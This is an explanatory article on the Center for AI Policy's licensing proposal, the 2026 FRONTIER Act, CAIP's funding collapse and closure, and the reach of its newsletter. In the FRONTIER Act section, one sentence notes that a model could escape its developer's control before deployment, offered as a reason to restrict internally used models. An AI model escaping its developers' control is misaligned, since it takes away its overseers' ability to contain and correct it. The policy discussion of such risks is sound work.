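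The deepest disagreement, over whether the government should have the final say at all, outlived CAIP. Transformer reported that OpenAI, in a June 2026 policy blueprint, accepted that a federal body should have to evaluate the most capable models, but not that it should be able to "approve or block deployments". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed even a voluntary testing scheme that President Trump had just set up, partly because he thought it laid the groundwork for licensing.

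Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that companies could legally deploy any model, however dangerous, and that it was unreasonable to bet the world's future on every developer always being responsible. This is the best argument for a permit. Evaluating models without the power to refuse a permit works well with responsible companies, which would probably have fixed any problems anyway, but does little about reckless ones. However, an incompetent or vindictive administration could do a lot of harm with that power. The argument over licensing is largely about how dangerous AI is, because people who think catastrophe is likely will be more willing to accept this risk.

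### The smaller Action Plan

For offices that were not ready for any of this, CAIP had its 2025 Action Plan, which was three months older than RAIA and contained three "bite-sized" policies: whistleblower protection, better cybersecurity, and safety planning for frontier models. CAIP called them "shovel-ready" and told offices that wanted to act on AI that year to start with them.

The two proposals fit together reasonably well. Whistleblowers and safety plans would give the government information it would need to run a permit system later, and CAIP believed that every step towards RAIA was worth taking. But a congressional office that had backed the easier proposal might feel that it had dealt with AI. The Action Plan contains no power to stop a company from releasing a model, which RAIA was meant to create.

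### The FRONTIER Act of 2026

The main federal bill on frontier AI safety in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte also sponsors the House versions of the whistleblower and CREATE AI bills. In June, he and Trahan released a 269-page draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Transformer called the draft "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet" but doubted that it would advance.

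According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with duties that grow with the size of the company. All of them would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deployed it, and report serious safety incidents to the government. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in recent spending on AI development would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. These requirements are close to the safety planning in CAIP's Action Plan. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed outside organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions were good enough.

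Like RAIA, the FRONTIER Act has outside auditors, a new federal official and emergency powers, but unlike RAIA, it doesn't require permits. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* made the same point about the June draft, which relied on disclosure and audits "rather than requiring government approval before deployment". RAIA would require a developer to satisfy the regulator before deploying a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the developer deploy it unless the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk" and ordered it to stop. The developer could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

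The auditors may also have less power than safety advocates hoped. An aide to Trahan had told Transformer that the final bill would make companies do whatever their auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, but the summary of the introduced bill mentions no such duty. It also defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to cure several diseases could therefore pass with a risk that CAIP would have found intolerable. The summary says the government may raise the thresholds for coverage but does not mention lowering them, which would be a serious weakness if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

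In other respects the FRONTIER Act goes further than CAIP's description of RAIA. It defines a catastrophe as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, while CAIP wrote about risks that could kill millions. It also lets the Secretary restrict a model that a company is only developing or using internally. CAIP's press release mentions permits only for deployment, but a model could escape its developer's control before it is deployed.

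The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reporting. Its main targets are recent safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Several safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, had opposed the June draft, which would have overridden a wider range of state laws. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September.

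## Why the newsletter ended and what effect it had

### The last two months

In early May 2025, Green-Lowe published an appeal for donations, warning that CAIP would have to close within 30 days unless it found new money. CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank and needed at least $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for the salaries and health insurance of ten people. He saw no good way to shrink the organization, which already had only two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress.

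He still hoped for money from five sources, but the timing was bad. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay until September or October, and the Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, two readers of *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* gave $10,000 and $30,000, together enough to keep CAIP going for about nine days.

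Kraus announced the closure in issue 77, around the end of May, but said there was "a chance that new donations will revive CAIP". CAIP then laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve so it could still review draft bills confidentially and support a network of young advocates. CAIP estimated on its website that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. By September, a former staff member had written that CAIP was "no more".

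The newsletter's last post went out about a month after issue 77. Reletter has its headline, which recommends another newsletter, *The Output*, and its opening lines, which describe the situation as "still evolving". It is unclear who writes *The Output*. Kraus is an obvious candidate because he had just told readers he hoped to keep publishing similar analysis in a personal capacity. But his later biography at Lawfare mentions *AI Policy Weekly* and not *The Output*, so CAIP may have been recommending someone else's work.

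### CAIP's own mistakes

Fundraising had been easy in 2024. Green-Lowe recalled that several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls. Recruiting a new employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took about one hour. He chose the size of the team on that basis, but in 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half.

Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. He said none offered a specific criticism. They told him that other groups looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

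The former staff member, who had spent two years at CAIP, wrote in a September 2025 post-mortem that it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only part of this. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The former staff member at first mainly blamed the funders, but gave more weight to CAIP's mistakes after several people who knew the funding world did so, and still wanted a successor to CAIP.

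One of the two founders was presumably Larsen, CAIP's first chief executive, who left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe gave two rather different explanations for Larsen's departure. In one comment on the appeal, he wrote that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed in the short time left before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and wanted to do research and forecasting instead. In another, he agreed with a reader that Larsen had "lost interest, mostly for private reasons", and complained that funders had relied on this far too heavily.

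If the first explanation is right, funders had reason to care, since a founder's doubts about whether his organisation can succeed are evidence about the organisation. But the dates don't fit very well. Larsen left in the same year that donors were writing cheques after half an hour, so the news must have either reached funders late or mattered only when they next reviewed their grants.

A donor also complained that CAIP's achievements were hard to verify and that its staff had rarely posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Green-Lowe conceded that CAIP should have posted earlier, and said it had appealed to the public only after its institutional funding unexpectedly ended. He denied that it had been secretive, citing its weekly newsletter, open events and annual report. He had also sent this donor a 15-page estimate of how much CAIP had reduced the chance of catastrophe.

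### The case against the funders

Green-Lowe blamed the funders at much greater length in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series that began with the appeal. He estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that this was backwards. To explain the imbalance, he went through the public profiles of the people handling AI safety grants at five large funders. He found one definite expert in political advocacy, five possible ones and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each possible expert as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15 percent of one, for a total of five, compared with 19 academic-style researchers. He concluded that funders favoured research because it was what they knew.

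The weights are arbitrary, but the funders clearly employed many more researchers than experienced advocates. This imbalance could explain why advocacy gets little money overall, but it doesn't explain well why CAIP lost half its income in one year, because the funders' staff presumably had much the same backgrounds in 2024.

Green-Lowe also objected that funders judged applications informally. He had spent five years helping counties distribute money for homelessness services using published scoring systems. A housing programme might earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. No AI safety funder told him how many meetings or amended bills it expected for its money. He wrote that if he had known these expectations in 2023, he might have declined the work and saved everyone the expense. He had a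 point, but lobbying is harder to score than housing, because a county can count apartments and CAIP was preparing for a political opportunity that might be years away.

The former staff member estimated that about $20 million of the roughly $800 million in annual AI safety funding, or 2.5 percent, went to direct advocacy. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 percent. The staff member thought that few funders opposed advocacy altogether, but that most held it to an unreasonably high standard because of two worries.

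One worry is that a mediocre group uses up time that staffers would otherwise give to a better one. The staff member replied that the competition for time is mainly between causes, and that a good event raises interest in the whole subject. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, came to CAIP's demonstration day in February 2025 and later attended other AI safety events. But this is only one example, and the post-mortem stresses how little time staffers have for AI, so a bad meeting could make things harder for the next advocate.

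The other worry is that advocacy can backfire, either by making AI safety a partisan issue or by producing a flawed law that Congress never repeals. CAIP had built relationships with congressional offices in both parties, and the staff member argued that AI was becoming a political issue with or without safety advocates. Congress could keep a flawed law from becoming permanent by giving it an expiry date. Partisanship is harder to guard against, because an advocate may not find out until long afterwards which article or meeting annoyed one of the parties.

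Tax law was also an obstacle. Many foundations cannot give to a 501(c)(4) group, and an ordinary charity that gives too much to one risks its own tax status. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the eight on Green-Lowe's list, does not seem to have funded any such group, so its refusal is weak evidence about CAIP itself. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, was also on the list, but its representative commented on *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that it "hadn't spoken with CAIP previously". The representative added that Manifund was happy to help, though it too had a limited budget for 501(c)(4) groups. Green-Lowe may have been thinking of individual grant-makers who use the platform.

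Some readers suspected that funders had other motives. One said that many big funders have investments in AI companies, or close ties to people who do, and might avoid groups that could slow those companies down. The reader was not confident of this, and pointed out that Tallinn had funded CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic. Another reader, who worked in government relations, wondered whether press coverage linking AI safety groups to their wealthy backers had scared donors away.

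The most serious objection came from a commenter who was reluctant to donate because so many funders had already refused. The commenter reasoned that funders usually know more than the public and seldom publish their criticisms, so a group that all of them have rejected is probably not worth funding, however persuasive its appeal. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted a funder's judgment if anyone had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic.

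The commenter's rule is sensible for a small donor with no inside knowledge, but it works only if the funders decided independently. Some had relied on what third parties told them. If they had all heard the same rumour, eight refusals would be hardly stronger evidence than one.

Funders' doubts about CAIP itself were probably the main reason it had trouble raising money, since other advocacy groups were still getting grants. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Future of Life Institute had recently funded Encode, which had co-sponsored California's SB 1047. But CAIP was unusual in openly asking Congress for binding rules to prevent catastrophe, and funders may have disliked that more than its management. None of the funders has publicly explained its decision.

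A successor might have more potential donors. In July 2026 Transformer quoted Anton Leicht, who expected newly rich employees of AI companies to start spending money on policy within a year. But their wealth would come from the companies that a group like CAIP wanted to regulate.

### What CAIP could show for its work

By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories in under two years. Eight of the events were Capitol Hill briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers. Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At about 50 meetings a quarter, this can be true only of the few dozen staffers who worked on AI most closely.

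Meetings show effort, but it is more impressive that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. According to Green-Lowe, the edits included changes like strengthening a safety office or protecting the financial independence of safety officials. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's unwritten rules, so outsiders cannot check his claim. None of the three bills passed.

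CAIP's endorsements are easier to check. Three sponsors had quoted the group in their press releases by the time of the appeal, and Grassley's release on the whistleblower bill, which came shortly afterwards, probably makes four. CAIP was the only group listed as endorsing the bill on screening synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe found this "pretty insane" because the bill was uncontroversial and would have cost $5 million. A bill's first endorsement probably helps it more than its twentieth. The former staff member cited research showing that bills with more endorsements attract more co-sponsors, but popular bills would attract more of both even if endorsements had no effect.

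CAIP also had some influence on elected politicians, or at least on their wording. It endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments in language that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. In the spring of 2025, several offices invited CAIP to suggest safety measures for the next defence and spending bills. It submitted 15 proposals but ran out of money within weeks.

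Nearly all these claims come from people who worked at CAIP, and Green-Lowe made his while asking for donations. One outside collaborator, who was sympathetic to the group, praised it on LessWrong and recalled that a staffer had called one of its demonstrations "terrifying". The former staff member's answer to whether the work had any impact was "we don't really know".

### Who read the newsletter

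There is even less evidence about the newsletter. In his appeal, Green-Lowe described how CAIP tried to influence Congress through meetings, panels, happy hours, articles and volunteers, but he left out the newsletter. He included it further down in a list of what CAIP had produced, as 70 issues "sent to over 2,000 followers". The post-mortem doesn't mention it. Both writers evidently considered it a minor part of CAIP's work.

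In a later comment, Green-Lowe said the newsletter had 1,400 subscribers. The larger number may include people who followed CAIP on LinkedIn and X, where it also posted each issue, so 1,400 is the safer estimate of the mailing list. He did not say how many subscribers worked in Congress or how many opened the emails. Even if a third had been congressional staff, there would have been fewer than one for each member of Congress.

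The readers who responded publicly were not clearly the intended ones. Of the two who left condolences under issue 77, one was raising money for another AI governance project and the other was the reader who had sent music to Kraus. Reletter shows fewer than ten reactions to each of the last five posts. These responses are weak evidence of readership, since a congressional staffer has little reason to react publicly to an advocacy group's email.

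There is no known example of a member of Congress, a hearing witness or a journalist citing the newsletter. It could still have had some effect. For example, a staffer might have read about a bill in *AI Policy Weekly*, mentioned it to a colleague and forgotten where they had read about it.

### Kraus's later work and today's newsletters

After leaving the Center for AI Policy, Kraus wrote about AI at Lawfare on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He is now an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, where he was previously a research assistant. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter* comes out about every two weeks and requires no technical background. Its late-2026 issues are credited to people other than Kraus.

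Policy professionals now have many alternatives. The *Alliance AI Brief*, a weekly newsletter that The Alliance for Secure AI writes for policymakers and their staff, is the closest to *AI Policy Weekly* in frequency and readership. Transformer also publishes a weekly briefing for policymakers. It began as a private summary for a few hundred AI professionals, and Transformer now has a senior policy reporter who focuses on Washington. Alisar Mustafa's weekly *The AI Policy Newsletter* had passed 100 issues by June 2026, and Alex Friedland's *policy.ai*, from CSET, comes out monthly.

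*AI Policy Daily* is an email for readers who want news every morning. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Your day in AI policy starts here*, the institute's founder, Daniel Colson, first compiled it for his staff because no single source covered the wire services, trade press, committee schedules and research papers they needed. The institute then built software to help with the research and started sending the results to friends.
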